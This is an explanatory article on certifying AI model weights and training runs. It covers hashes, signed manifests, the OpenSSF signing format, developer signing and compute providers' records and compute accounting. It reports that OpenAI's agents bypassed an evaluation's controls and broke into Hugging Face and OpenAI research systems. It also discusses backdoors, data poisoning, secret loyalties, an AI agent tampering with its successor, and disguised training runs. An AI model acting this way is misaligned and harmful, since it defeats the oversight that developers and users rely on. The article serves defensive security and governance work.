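# Certifying AI training runs and model weights: developers, compute providers and government registries

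## What it means to certify a training run or a set of weights

An AI model is stored and shared as a set of files. These contain mostly weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. A training run is a long computation that starts with largely arbitrary weights and changes them step by step in response to data. Certifying a model means giving other people grounds to believe something about the files or the training run, normally through a signed statement from a party they trust.

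Certification is needed because models change hands. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that publishes tools for signing models, notes that the team that trains a large general-purpose model is generally not the team that puts it into service. A hospital or software company that downloads a model from a public site receives very large files labelled with a well-known name, and it wants to know whether they are the model the name implies. It can't tell by reading them, because nobody can spot a few altered values among billions of numbers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a survey on models whose weights anyone can download, gives "What model is this?" as the recipient's first question and what has happened to the model since its release as the second.

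In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing models, disclosed that an AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The intruder got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets, and that the company had verified its container images and software packages as clean. The first claim is weaker than the second because it depends on where and how thoroughly the company looked, which users have to take on trust. A user who already had a trustworthy fingerprint of the files could have checked her own copy without asking anyone.

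### Hashes, signatures and attestations

The fingerprint is a hash. A cryptographic hash function takes a string of bits of any length and returns one of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA-256, a common choice for models. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, gives two conditions that such a function should meet. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces an output chosen in advance, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that produce the same output. Files that share a hash must exist, because there are more possible files than 256-bit strings, so security depends on nobody having the computing power or the mathematics to find a pair. Similar inputs don't give similar hashes either. The letters b and c differ by one bit in the standard encoding of text, but SHA-256 turns b into a value that begins 3e23e816 and c into one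 that begins 2e7d2c03.

A developer can also publish the hash of a training dataset without revealing anything readable about the data. If she later shows an auditor a dataset, the auditor can hash it and check whether it is the same one. Cryptographers call the published value a commitment. (If outsiders could guess the data, the developer mixes in a random string before hashing so that they can't check their guesses against the hash.) *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the overlap between the two fields, describes a scheme called ZkAudit that builds on this idea. The provider commits to its training data and weights, and supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that training on the data produced the weights and reveals nothing else. Auditors can then ask for further calculations over the committed material. Without such a proof, a commitment shows that the data have not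 changed since the hash was published, but it doesn't show that anyone trained on them.

A hash does not show who made it. Anyone can hash a file, and an intruder who replaces a file on a download page can usually replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature deals with this by using a pair of keys. The signer signs with a private key, which she keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. NIST's entry *digital signature* lists three things the method provides: evidence of where the data came from, evidence that nobody has altered them, and protection against the signer later denying that she signed. Signing does not keep the file's contents secret.

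The recipient still has to know whose public key she has. She can check this with a certificate, which NIST defines as a set of data that links a public key to its owner and carries the signature of a certification authority, "a trusted party". The authority has a key too, and someone must vouch for that. The chain ends at a root key, which the user's software accepts without further proof. How the holders of all these keys protect them, including whether they keep them offline or on networked machines, matters a great deal.

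What a bare signature means is a matter of convention. It might mean "we made this", or "we tested this and think it fit for use", and signer and reader must settle which beforehand. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for securing the supply of software, recommends attestations instead. An attestation is a signed statement with two parts: a subject, usually a file identified by its hash, and a predicate, which is whatever the signer claims about the subject. The signature then establishes only who made the statement. An attestation can therefore be perfectly valid and also false. (Hardware engineers use the same word for something narrower, a report that a chip signs about the program loaded into a protected area of it, the trusted execution environment or TEE.)

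### A model in three files

In this example, a developer has a model in three files and hashes each one. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four digits.

| File | Contents | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | the model's layout: how many layers, of what size | 41c0… |
| tokenizer.json | rules for cutting text into pieces | 9be7… |
| model.safetensors | the weights | d25a… |

The developer writes the file names and hashes into a fourth file, the manifest, and signs it. One signature then covers the whole model, and the manifest stays tiny however large the weights are. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents an industry format that works this way. The recipient checks the signature on the manifest with the developer's public key, hashes the three files herself, and compares her results with the hashes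 in the manifest.

Suppose the model has seven billion 16-bit weights, or 112 billion bits in total, and somebody flips the sign bit of one weight, changing it from 0.5 to −0.5. The model would very probably behave as before, and no test of its answers would reveal the change. But the hash of the weights file would now begin with, say, 08f3 instead of the d25a listed in the manifest, so the check would fail and the recipient could see which file doesn't match.

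An attacker who alters the weights can also write their new hash into the manifest, but then the developer's signature no longer matches the manifest. If he signs the altered manifest with his own key, the signature is valid only under that key, and a recipient who requires a certificate in the developer's name will reject it. If he steals the developer's private key, the altered files pass every check. A check can also fail without malice, for example when a download is interrupted. A passed check shows that the key holder signed these files, and a bad model will pass if the developer signed it.

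### Four claims

People who speak of a "verified" or "certified" model may have any of four things in mind:

- (a) This is the file that the developer released.
- (b) It came out of this training run.
- (c) The run used the stated data, code and amount of computing.
- (d) The model behaves as stated.

The manifest establishes only (a), and only if the key is sound. A developer can use its genuine key to sign weights from a different run, or weights that it copied from a competitor and renamed. Conversely, a leaked checkpoint, which is a snapshot of the weights that the developer saved partway through training, comes from the run but is not the release.

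For people who use a model over the internet and never receive its files, (a) becomes a question about which model the company's servers are running. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe how a dishonest provider could show an auditor one model and deploy another without users being able to tell. It seems possible to close this gap. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes proof of which version is running as technically tractable with current methods, but lists assurance about training as a direction for future research.

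Training is harder because there is nothing to compare the weights with. A suspicious user of ordinary software can often rebuild the program from its source code and check whether the result matches. Aguirre and Millet explain that this generally fails for (b) because the same code, run twice on the same data, can yield different weights, and repeating a large run is very expensive. The weights can differ partly because graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Evidence for (b) therefore has to come largely from records kept during the run. Such records are hard to keep and check, according to Banerjee and Aarne (2026) in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The weights change constantly during training, so there is no stable hash to check against, and a record of every step, with its weights, data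 batches and random seeds, would probably exceed the available storage. The weights do hold some evidence of their own history. *Open Technical Problems* reports that researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from weights alone. This can expose a renamed copy, but it doesn't show which run produced the model.

A genuine run can have a false description, so (c) needs separate treatment. Aguirre and Millet observe that a provider could present a false or partial training set, and that even honest companies under competitive pressure have reasons to under-report how much training went into a model and how many unplanned changes they made. Omissions are difficult to rule out because showing that a run used a given dataset doesn't show that it used nothing else. *Training Witnesses* (2026) treats proving that a model's training matched its declared data as a separate problem from signing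 files.

Claim (d) concerns the model's behaviour rather than its history. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) state that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only under chosen conditions. A complete and truthful record of training would not rule one out either. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher who planted text in public code repositories. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, was trained on that text, which gave users a way round its safeguards. Its developer could have signed the right file, from the right run, with an honest list of data, and (a), (b) and (c) would all have been true despite the backdoor.

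Tan and colleagues divide the claims differently, separating training claims (data, code, software environment, settings, hardware, logs) from release claims (the file's identity, its format, the results of scans and tests, the permissions it needs to run). Their release claims combine (a) and part of (d). They also add a rule for using the evidence. An organisation sets up a gate that every outside model must pass, and each claim must carry the hash of the file it concerns, so that nobody can attach one model's good report to another model. In their worked example, a team downloads a checkpoint with no signing identity, in a format that can run code on loading. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and records what is missing. The paper presents a design and a plan for testing it, but no results yet.

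### Who might break them

Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised changes that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. They classify attacks on integrity by the attacker's goal, which is either sabotage, making the model less capable, less reliable or costlier to run, or subversion, making it serve the attacker. Ordinary performance tests tend to reveal sabotage. Subversion covers a wider range of attacks. A consistent political slant is at the mild end, and testers can find it by asking enough political questions. Backdoors are harder to find because they lie dormant until triggered. Banerjee and Aarne rank secret loyalties as the worst. A model with a secret loyalty covertly acts on the attacker's behalf across many kinds of situations, without a specific trigger that testers could find.

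For certification, an attacker's method matters at least as much as the attacker's aim. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main method. Outsiders can poison the public text that developers collect for the first and largest stage of training. Later stages mostly use private data, which an attacker needs an insider to poison. Banerjee and Aarne worry less about crude edits to the weights, because a developer who compares the damaged model with its saved checkpoints will see the drop in performance. They also worry about model swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned version elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. They recommend signed checkpoints and hash comparisons against swaps, and other defences against poisoning, such as auditing the data and monitoring the model in use.

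The report names four kinds of attacker. States are the most likely, with large budgets, a stock of undisclosed software flaws and a record of similar operations. Insiders come next, especially executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as business. Terrorist groups might also try, probably by crudely poisoning public data. The fourth kind is an AI agent whose goals have drifted from its developer's and that tampers with its successor's training. The report leaves out criminals seeking money because theft and ransom pay better.

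Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models were probably not yet capable of such tampering. OpenAI has since reported that the agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion were its own models, which bypassed the controls on an internal cybersecurity evaluation and also broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI says they were trying to solve the evaluation, which does not imply that they would interfere with a successor, but such interference would start in research infrastructure of that kind.

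This threat model mostly treats the developer as the victim, except for its executives, and leaves out the company that owns the machines and the developer's own government. The table adds all three, since each might be asked to certify. It counts a foreign intelligence service as an outside intruder or as the recruiter of an insider. The last row covers a state's power over firms on its own territory.

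| Who | (a) released file | (b) this run | (c) data, code, computing | (d) behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | replaces files on a download site | swaps a checkpoint | alters the stored dataset | poisons public text |
| Insider | signs the wrong files | slips in weights from a private run | adds data and leaves it out of the log | trains in a backdoor |
| AI agent with access | obtains a signing credential | swaps a checkpoint | edits training code | shapes its successor's goals |
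| Dishonest developer | serves a model other than the audited one | passes off another run's weights | omits data, understates computing | trains the model to pass the tests |
| Compute provider | alters files it stores or serves | swaps a checkpoint on its own machines | misreports the computing used | tampers with the run |
| Government | compels a signature | compels a false record | compels silence about a dataset | orders hidden behaviour |

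Security engineers traditionally divide their subject into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has been the most neglected of the three in AI. Outages immediately cost a company revenue, so it has a commercial reason to protect availability. Confidentiality has had at least one thorough study, a RAND report on preventing the theft of weights, which includes a threat model and a scheme of defences. Integrity, they say, has no equivalent. Companies can also lose their reputations over integrity failures, so this doesn't fully explain the neglect, but their report gives some further reasons. Poisoned data leave no obvious mark on the finished model, so a company may never learn that it has a problem, and many of the defences slow researchers down every day. The neglect is even odder for models that anyone can download, because they have no secret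 weights to steal and their users depend entirely on integrity.

### Four answers

There are four main options for who should certify. The developer could sign its own models, as software companies sign their programs. The compute provider, the company that owns or operates the data centre, could certify what ran on its machines. A government could keep a registry, an official list of models or training runs with information that identifies each one. Or inspectors could rely on none of these parties and look for ways to detect dishonesty about AI development from the outside without exposing sensitive data, as nacicankaya proposes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*.

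## The case for developers signing their own models

The simplest option is for the developer to sign the model. The developer chose the data, wrote the training code and kept the checkpoints. A cloud company can see that its machines were in use, and a government office can record what companies report, but both would have to start from the developer's account of what went into the model. Supporters of developer signing therefore see little point in adding a third party that knows less about the model.

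Much of the case appears in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project. The document's editors, who work at Google, NVIDIA and Thomson Reuters, stress timing because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. A signature made when training ends therefore gives more assurance than one made at publication. The developer is best placed to make that earlier signature, and CoSAI recommends that developers sign at both points.

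If the developer signs a model's files before they leave the company, users also needn't trust the site that hosts them. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list the replacement of a model with malware among the risks of sharing models openly, and report that attackers have already exploited some of these risks. CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates the danger from a malicious or hacked distributor, which is true only if recipients check the signature and the distributor plays no part in making it.

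Developers can sign their own models without a new institution, because each recipient decides whose signatures to accept. Checking the files needn't add much delay either. Kliukovkin (2026) found in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that hashing a model's files as they arrived added less than 0.1% to the time a server needs to fetch the model, while a separate pass after the download added up to 53%. Human effort may be the larger burden. Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing* that awkward tools can lead people to configure signing wrongly or skip the check.

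### How the OpenSSF format works

The format that Maruseac and colleagues introduced, OpenSSF Model Signing or OMS, builds on the signed manifest described earlier. Signing takes four steps.

1. The signing program hashes each file in the model's folder. It can hash many files in parallel, and a recipient who needs only one of several versions of the weights can later check that version alone. For extremely large models, CoSAI suggests hashing portions of files.
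2. The program puts the list of names and hashes into a fixed order and layout, so that the same files always produce the same list. It then writes the list as a statement in in-toto, an open format for attestations about software. It can also compute one root hash for the whole model, which other documents can cite.
3. The program signs the statement and puts statement and signature together in an "envelope", which, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, saves having a separate file for each.
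4. It adds whatever a recipient needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. The result, called a bundle, is one small file that sits beside the model.

The designers kept the signature outside the model file because they would otherwise have had to adapt every model format in use, and new formats keep appearing.

Checking works as in the three-file example. The recipient has to tell the program whose signature she expects, and OMS lets signers identify themselves in three main ways.

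| Identity | What the signer uses | What the recipient must know |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore | an account with a login service, for a person or an automated job | the account name and the login service |
| Certificate | a private key, and a certificate linking it to the signer | the root certificate to trust |
| Plain key pair | a private key | the matching public key |

Sigstore is a set of open tools and services for signing software. It issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model and records the signature in a public log. Google recommends it as the default because the average developer would not want to manage keys and replace stolen ones. Companies that already run their own certificate systems can keep them. A plain key pair is the simplest to create, but the recipient has to get the public key from a source they trust. According to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the project's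 documentation, signers can also keep their keys in hardware devices.

IBM uses the first option for its Granite models. Its instructions have the user specify both the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and the IBM login service that confirms it. NVIDIA uses certificates, and its instructions have the user download NVIDIA's certificate from the same online catalogue that supplies the models. This is convenient but somewhat weakens the check. An intruder who controlled the catalogue could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and only a user who had the genuine certificate from elsewhere would notice.

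The signature protects only the files on the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through a model's templates and auxiliary files, which publishers often change or add after signing the weights. Signing the entire release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but the paper reports that this is rare on open model sites. Publishers can already use OMS to sign every file in the folder.

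### Who signs, and what people run

NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. It signs each model just before publication, so the signature doesn't cover anything that happened earlier. NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA vouches for the copy it distributes, but a user who wants Meta to vouch for the original weights needs a signature from Meta.

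Other companies are more tentative. IBM labels its model signing experimental, and Red Hat's *Technology previews* lists model signing and checking as features still in preview. Google's security team and Kaggle, a model-sharing site that Google owns, built a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) explains that the site signs under the uploader's account name, and recommends that such sites also act as the login service. This spares authors any effort. But an intruder who took over the site could then sign anything as any author, which would again expose users to a compromised distributor, the risk that signing was meant to remove. The public log would record the false signature, but the author would have to be watching the log to catch it.

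Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models for 2026. The nearest measurement is from *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which examined signatures on Hugging Face and three registries for ordinary software. Kalu, Torres-Arias and Davis, in *Software Signing*, summarise its finding as "open-source packages are mostly unsigned". Checking lags behind signing. Kliukovkin says that producers are adopting signing, citing NVIDIA, but that operators still have to set up the check by hand when they download a model to a server. Kliukovkin has proposed an automatic check for KServe, a widely used program for running models on servers, whose developers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026.

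Many people also run a file that the developer never signed. To fit a model on an ordinary computer, they use a quantised copy, in which someone, usually a third party, has compressed each weight from 16 bits to around 4. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of such copies in GGUF, a common format. Two contained no suitable weights file. For each of the other 198, too little information was recorded for an outsider to repeat the compression and get the same file, bit for bit.

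In 148 of the cases, the original weights and calibration data were obtainable, and the only thing missing was a record of the compression software and how it was built. That record matters because some builds merge a multiplication and an addition into a single operation, which rounds differently from two separate ones. The software then chooses slightly different scales for some blocks of weights and writes different bytes. Two honest people can therefore start from the same signed model and end up with different files, and neither can prove that the other didn't tamper.

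The problem looks fixable for recent software. For four repositories from one publisher, Liu and Tsai supplied a compiler setting and the precision at which the publisher had stored each part of the model, both of which the model's description left out. They then reproduced seven of eight files exactly on standard PC processors. They also explain that the third party can't solve the problem by signing the compressed copy, because a dishonest third party can validly sign a backdoored copy and the signature doesn't tie the copy to the developer's weights.

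### The claimant model

CoSAI recommends treating all these signatures as claims, an approach it calls the claimant model. A model's producer signs a claim about the model. A recipient who trusts the producer checks the signature and accepts the claim if the signature is valid. If the claim later turns out to be false, she trusts the producer less. This approach makes each claim traceable to whoever made it, without assuming that the producer is honest.

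CoSAI sorts claims by content into three kinds. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a third kind covers any other property, such as a score on a particular test. Every claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A". CoSAI's document concentrates on producers, but A need not be the developer. A testing company could sign a separate claim about the same hash, and a hospital could refuse to run any model without such a claim.

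The same document describes three levels of maturity. An organisation at level 1 treats a model as a sealed package and signs its contents. At level 2 it links signatures, so that a fine-tuned or quantised model carries a reference to the signed model it came from. At level 3 the attestations hold structured information about the model's properties and how the developer made it. The recipient's software applies rules to that information, for example by rejecting any model trained on data from a source the recipient distrusts.

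NVIDIA's signatures are at level 1. OMS has a section for additional fields, but Maruseac and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that support for it was still to come, and CoSAI listed signed provenance as a goal for later releases. A level 2 signature would record which model the signer says a quantised copy came from, but Liu and Tsai's result shows that a recipient often couldn't confirm this.

### Signing that starts during training

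Google writes that signing a model during training and checking it before every use lets each user trust the model, "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". Several designs try to rely less on that assumption by recording more of what happens before the final signature. For a simple version, Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* suggests building signing into training software, so that the ordinary command for saving a model also signs it.

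*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) goes much further, describing a system built at Intel Labs that signs a record of each stage from data preparation to deployment. A small program runs beside the job and hashes every file that goes in or comes out. The job runs inside a TEE, the protected area of a chip described earlier, and at the end of the stage the program signs the record with a key generated inside the TEE. Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs. An auditor can follow these hashes from the finished model back to the original data, checking at every stage that the expected party did the work, that the files match and that the software ran as recorded.

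*Atlas* counts the developer among the possible attackers, which is unusual in work on model signing. It notes that developers might misstate what went into a model to evade regulation, plant a weakness or steal private information for profit. Spoczynski and colleagues hope to catch such misstatements by recording the training job as it runs instead of relying on a form filled in afterwards. The records would still list a poisoned dataset under its correct hash, but somebody would have to recognise it as poisoned.

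*Atlas* reports only small preliminary tests. These fine-tuned BERT, a small and fairly old language model, and a model that ranks search results, and training took less than 8% longer. The paper lists poor support for attestation on graphics chips as an obstacle and leaves training across many machines to future work. The largest training runs use many machines with graphics chips, so we can't infer much from the 8% figure about the overhead a leading developer would face.

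Records like these matter only if recipients insist on them. Tan and colleagues designed the gate described earlier for this purpose, and it can admit, quarantine or block a model. The design doesn't assume that most models come with signed records. When records are missing, the gate instead scans the files for malicious code and refuses formats that can run code on loading. An organisation with a suitable sandbox can also load a suspicious model there, watch for unexpected network connections, and block the quarantined model if any appear.

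Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on a malicious software package, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face and models with planted backdoors. Their main score is the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly, so the number of false alarms on clean models, which they also plan to count, will matter just as much. If the design works, it would also give developers a commercial reason to sign their models, since unsigned ones would sit in quarantine while someone reviewed them.

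*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes the longest chain of signatures, running from the training data to each answer the model gives. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. One person at a small company wrote it, and it has no standing as a standard. Such drafts expire after six months unless someone updates them, and this one is due to expire on 2 October 2026. Their cover text allows people to cite them only as "work in progress".

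Sharif's chain has up to five links: training data, weights, any quantised version, the deployed service, and the answer. Each signed record contains the hash of the one before. For the data, the developer builds a Merkle tree by hashing every document, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one value remains. The developer can later prove that a document was in the collection by showing only the hashes along its path to the top. For the 15 million documents in Sharif's example, that is about 24 hashes, because doubling 24 times gives nearly 17 million.

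Such a proof shows that a document is on the developer's list, but not that the list is complete. Sharif's example record also has fields where the developer states that all the data is licensed and that screening flagged no poisoned documents. The signature is valid even if these statements are false. For quantised models, the draft relies on limits on the error in each layer, and Liu and Tsai warn that a small, well-aimed change can stay within such limits.

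### When the developer is wrong or dishonest

The main objection to relying on developers is that a signature shows who vouches for a file, but can't reveal whether the developer is lying or doesn't know its own systems have been breached. A developer can also be tempted to leave something out to sell the model, satisfy regulators or keep its methods from competitors.

The conflict of interest can persist even when a company is fairly forthcoming. In August 2026 OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to analyse the event, and they produced 91 pages of their own. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Many of the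 important events did happen that week, so the choice was defensible, and OpenAI itself disclosed an earlier warning. The company under examination still decided how far the examiners could look. (The external auditors that OpenAI and five other companies have agreed to hire under a White House accord could face the same difficulty if the companies set their terms.)

Insiders are a problem even at an honest company, because they may hold genuine credentials. The Kaggle prototype lets only authorised accounts sign for an organisation, and Sigstore's public log gives a company a chance to notice a signature it never approved. CoSAI's advice to sign both after training and at publication makes it harder to swap files in between. These measures help against someone who signs the wrong files, but not against an insider who alters the data or code before training finishes, because the company will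 sign the resulting model itself.

A developer can also be mistaken in good faith. In August 2026, OpenAI published an account of an intrusion into its own research infrastructure, during which the company's agents altered settings on research computers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company concluded on 20 July that the activity it was investigating was probably related to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had therefore had a warning for about three weeks without grasping its importance.

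Altering settings is much less serious than altering weights. But if someone had tampered with a checkpoint during those weeks, OpenAI could have signed it in good faith, and every recipient's signature check would have passed.

OpenAI has since tightened security where it trains and tests models. It says that right after the incident it paused the use of its most advanced models on research machines for certain runs, including those that could execute code. It is also raising security standards there, at what it calls great cost and delay to its research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in mid-August that some training was still on hold, including the largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. These steps should make a future OpenAI signature more trustworthy, but outsiders can't tell from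 the signature how much more. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most security work before long, including defending against other models. The soundness of its signatures would then depend partly on its own models behaving well.

Supporters of developer signing can concede nearly all of these objections and still argue that a signed claim creates evidence, and with it liability. Suppose a developer signs a statement that a model with a certain hash scored 90% on a safety test. A year later, a customer repeats the test on the same file and gets 60%. The developer can't say it meant a different version, or quietly edit the claim as it could on a web page. Customers can stop trusting the developer, which is the penalty in the claimant model, and a court or regulator can use the dated statement. Signed records also help when nobody has lied, because investigators can use them to trace which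 later models came from a compromised one.

CoSAI's document tells producers that signing makes them "immune to claims of negligence or liability" if something fails. This seems wrong as a general rule. A signature can help a developer show that somebody else altered the model, but if the fault was already there when the developer signed, the signature helps prove the case against the developer.

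The reply has two weaknesses. Evidence is useful only once somebody discovers that a claim is false. Customers can repeat a test but not a training run, so a false claim about data may stand until an employee talks or somebody finds a way to prove from the records how a model was trained. Developers also choose how much to claim. One that signs only a list of hashes promises nothing about data, training or behaviour, so very little in its statement could turn out to be false. The threat of liability may even encourage this, because a cautious company lawyer will probably advise signing only the hashes unless customers or the law demand fuller claims.

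## The case for compute providers certifying training runs

A developer can leave the amount of computing out of its signed claims, but the company that rents it the machines has to measure their use to bill for it. If a developer rents 30,000 chips for three months, the provider knows how many it supplied and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) builds on this fact to propose that compute providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, checking developers much as banks check their customers under money-laundering rules and airlines check passengers. The paper is about enforcing regulation, but the checks could include a signed statement about a training run.

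### Few companies with good records

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips on a fast network, and few companies own that many. A regulator that works through these companies has only those few to deal with, and each usually serves several developers. The regulator can also ignore nearly all of their customers, because very few rent on that scale. Heim and colleagues propose four roles for providers and assess how feasible each was in 2024.

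| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | guards buildings, hardware and networks | good enough against opportunists, not against state-backed hackers |
| Record keeper | keeps data on who used which machines | already routine |
| Verifier | checks who customers are and what they say about their work | likely for identity, type of work and amount of computing, but not for code or data |
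| Enforcer | refuses or cuts off service | routine for a whole account, not yet possible for a particular model |

A compute provider certifies training runs in its role as a verifier, but the certificate also depends on the provider's security, since an intruder who can alter the usage records can falsify it. A provider can also act earlier than anyone who inspects a finished model. Heim and colleagues suggest it could withhold the chips until the developer proves it has notified the government of a large run.

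Researchers have developed the idea further than lawmakers have. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 mechanisms for overseeing AI hardware and rated providers' billing records as usable now. But it found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all still relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

### What a provider can see

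Providers have physical access to the machines, but they don't normally look at a customer's code, data or weights. Their terms of service forbid it except for maintenance or when the law requires it. Even without looking at these, providers can see a lot about how a customer uses the machines.

| Record | What it reveals | How a customer could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| names, payment details, internet addresses | who is renting | false papers or a front company |
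| type and number of chips, hours of use | the most computing the customer could have done | very difficult, because the provider allocates the chips |
| power draw, traffic between machines | the kind of work, and which machines worked together | reshape the work, usually at a cost in speed |
| load on each chip and its memory | roughly how much arithmetic the chips did | reshape the work, usually at a cost in speed |

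Workload classification means using such records to work out whether a customer is training a model, fine-tuning one, answering users' questions (inference), or doing something unrelated to AI, such as running a scientific simulation. A large training run is recognisable because it occupies thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, the machines exchange data in regular patterns, and little traffic passes to or from the internet. According to Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six commercial providers, companies often already collect this information to improve their services.

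Early classifiers identified AI jobs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn against relying on that figure, because the researchers who tested the classifiers ran most of the jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

Training is harder to detect when customers disguise it. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) spent five rounds devising disguises for training and retraining their classifier to detect them. The classifier used nine readings that Nvidia chips provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory in use, and had no access to code or data. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest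 disguises that it had not been trained on.

The method wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that were not training, so a provider with 1,000 such jobs would wrongly suspect about 30. It could require stronger evidence before flagging a job, but then it would miss more real training. The largest tests used eight chips, so they show little about how well the method would work on a cluster of 30,000.

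A classifier's output is better grounds for questioning a customer than for signing a certificate. In the procedure Heim and colleagues outline, the customer declares in advance what the machines are for, the classifier checks the declaration against the readings, and staff investigate when the two don't match or the result is unclear.

### Compute accounting

Heim and colleagues use the term compute accounting for methods of estimating how much computing a customer has consumed on a cluster. The unit is the operation, a single addition or multiplication. The simplest estimate multiplies four numbers:

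operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the work achieves. It is well below 100% in practice because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Take 30,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. At 40% utilisation:

30,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 9.3 × 10^25 operations

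This is just under 10^26, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a run. At 45% utilisation, the same chips over the same 90 days perform about 1.05 × 10^26 operations, and the developer has to report. The run reaches the threshold at just under 43% utilisation. The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its own records, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed. The provider has to estimate only utilisation, but an honest error of three percentage points can change whether the developer has to report. A developer that wants to avoid reporting therefore has a reason to suggest 40%.

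The provider can replace the assumption with measurements, since chips contain counters that record the instructions they carry out. But the counters measure what the chips did, which may differ from what the law covers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that chips often discard intermediate results during training to save memory, then calculate them again. It treats the extra operations as a gap that someone could exploit for hidden work. The extra operations also make it harder to tell whether a run has crossed the threshold. If the 40% in the example covers only the arithmetic that the model needs, and the chips repeated a tenth of it, the counters would show 1.03 × 10^26.

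The provider's total can also overstate the size of the main training run, because it covers everything on the customer's account, which may include several jobs. Suppose utilisation was 45% but a tenth of the work went on small experiments and failed starts. The main run then used about 9.4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. A rule with a threshold therefore needs to define which operations count, and a provider needs to classify workloads or rely on the customer's word to divide up the total.

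A provider can sign a statement that a customer stayed below the threshold from its billing records alone if the customer's chips could not have reached it even at full speed. For example, a customer with 10,000 of the same chips for 90 days could not have exceeded 7.8 × 10^25 operations. The customer with 30,000 chips could have performed up to 2.3 × 10^26 in that time, so the provider can't tell from those records whether the customer crossed the threshold.

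*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also uses "compute accounting" in a stricter sense, for when an operator must prove that no forbidden run took place. The operator must account for enough of its chips' time that the unexplained remainder is too small for such a run. It can do this, for instance, by letting a checker rerun part of the declared work. The cluster of 30,000 chips provides 64.8 million chip-hours in 90 days. A secret run of 10^26 operations would need at least 27.8 million of those chip-hours with the chips at full speed, so the operator would have to account for more than 37 million.

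An honest certificate for the example might read as follows. A customer that passed the provider's identity checks had 30,000 chips of a stated type, on one network, from 1 March to 29 May. The chips could have performed at most 2.3 × 10^26 operations. Measurements put the actual number between 0.9 and 1.1 × 10^26, and the pattern of use was consistent with training.

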